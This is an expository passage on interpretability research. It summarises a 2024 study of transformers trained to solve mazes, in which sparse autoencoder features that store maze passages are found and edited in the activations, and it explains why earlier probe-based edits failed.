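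The comparison is possible because we have a list of Manhattan's streets. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) considers the harder case of models such as GPT-4, many of which have contact with the world only through text.

### Mazes that exist only in the activations

In maze-solving networks, too, an edit succeeds where a longer input fails. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on mazes of 5 by 5 and 6 by 6 cells within a 7-by-7 grid. The input lists the open passages between cells in random order, with a semicolon after each, then the start and the target. The network has to write the path between them. Unlike the taxi model, which could learn one fixed map, it has to build a new map from each input.

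Spies and colleagues studied two networks in which parts of the first layer gather the two cells of a passage at the semicolon that follows it. To find the stored passages without deciding in advance what to look for, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. One network had a separate feature for each passage, while the other combined a feature for the passage with a general one for semicolons. An earlier study, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, had found that probes could read the maze, but Spies and colleagues report that editing with such probes had not worked. They suggest that it failed because of the two-part storage, since an edit along a probe's direction would also disturb the general feature.

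Switching on the feature for a passage could make a network produce a route through a wall, as if the input had listed a passage there. Adding passages this way worked better than removing them.

The network with two-part storage fails when the input lists more passages than its training mazes had. But when Spies and colleagues added the extra passage by editing the network's activations, and kept the input to a length seen in training, the network used the passage correctly in 35 percent of cases. So at least part of the failure comes from processing a longer list, since the network can sometimes find a path through a maze that it can't handle as text.
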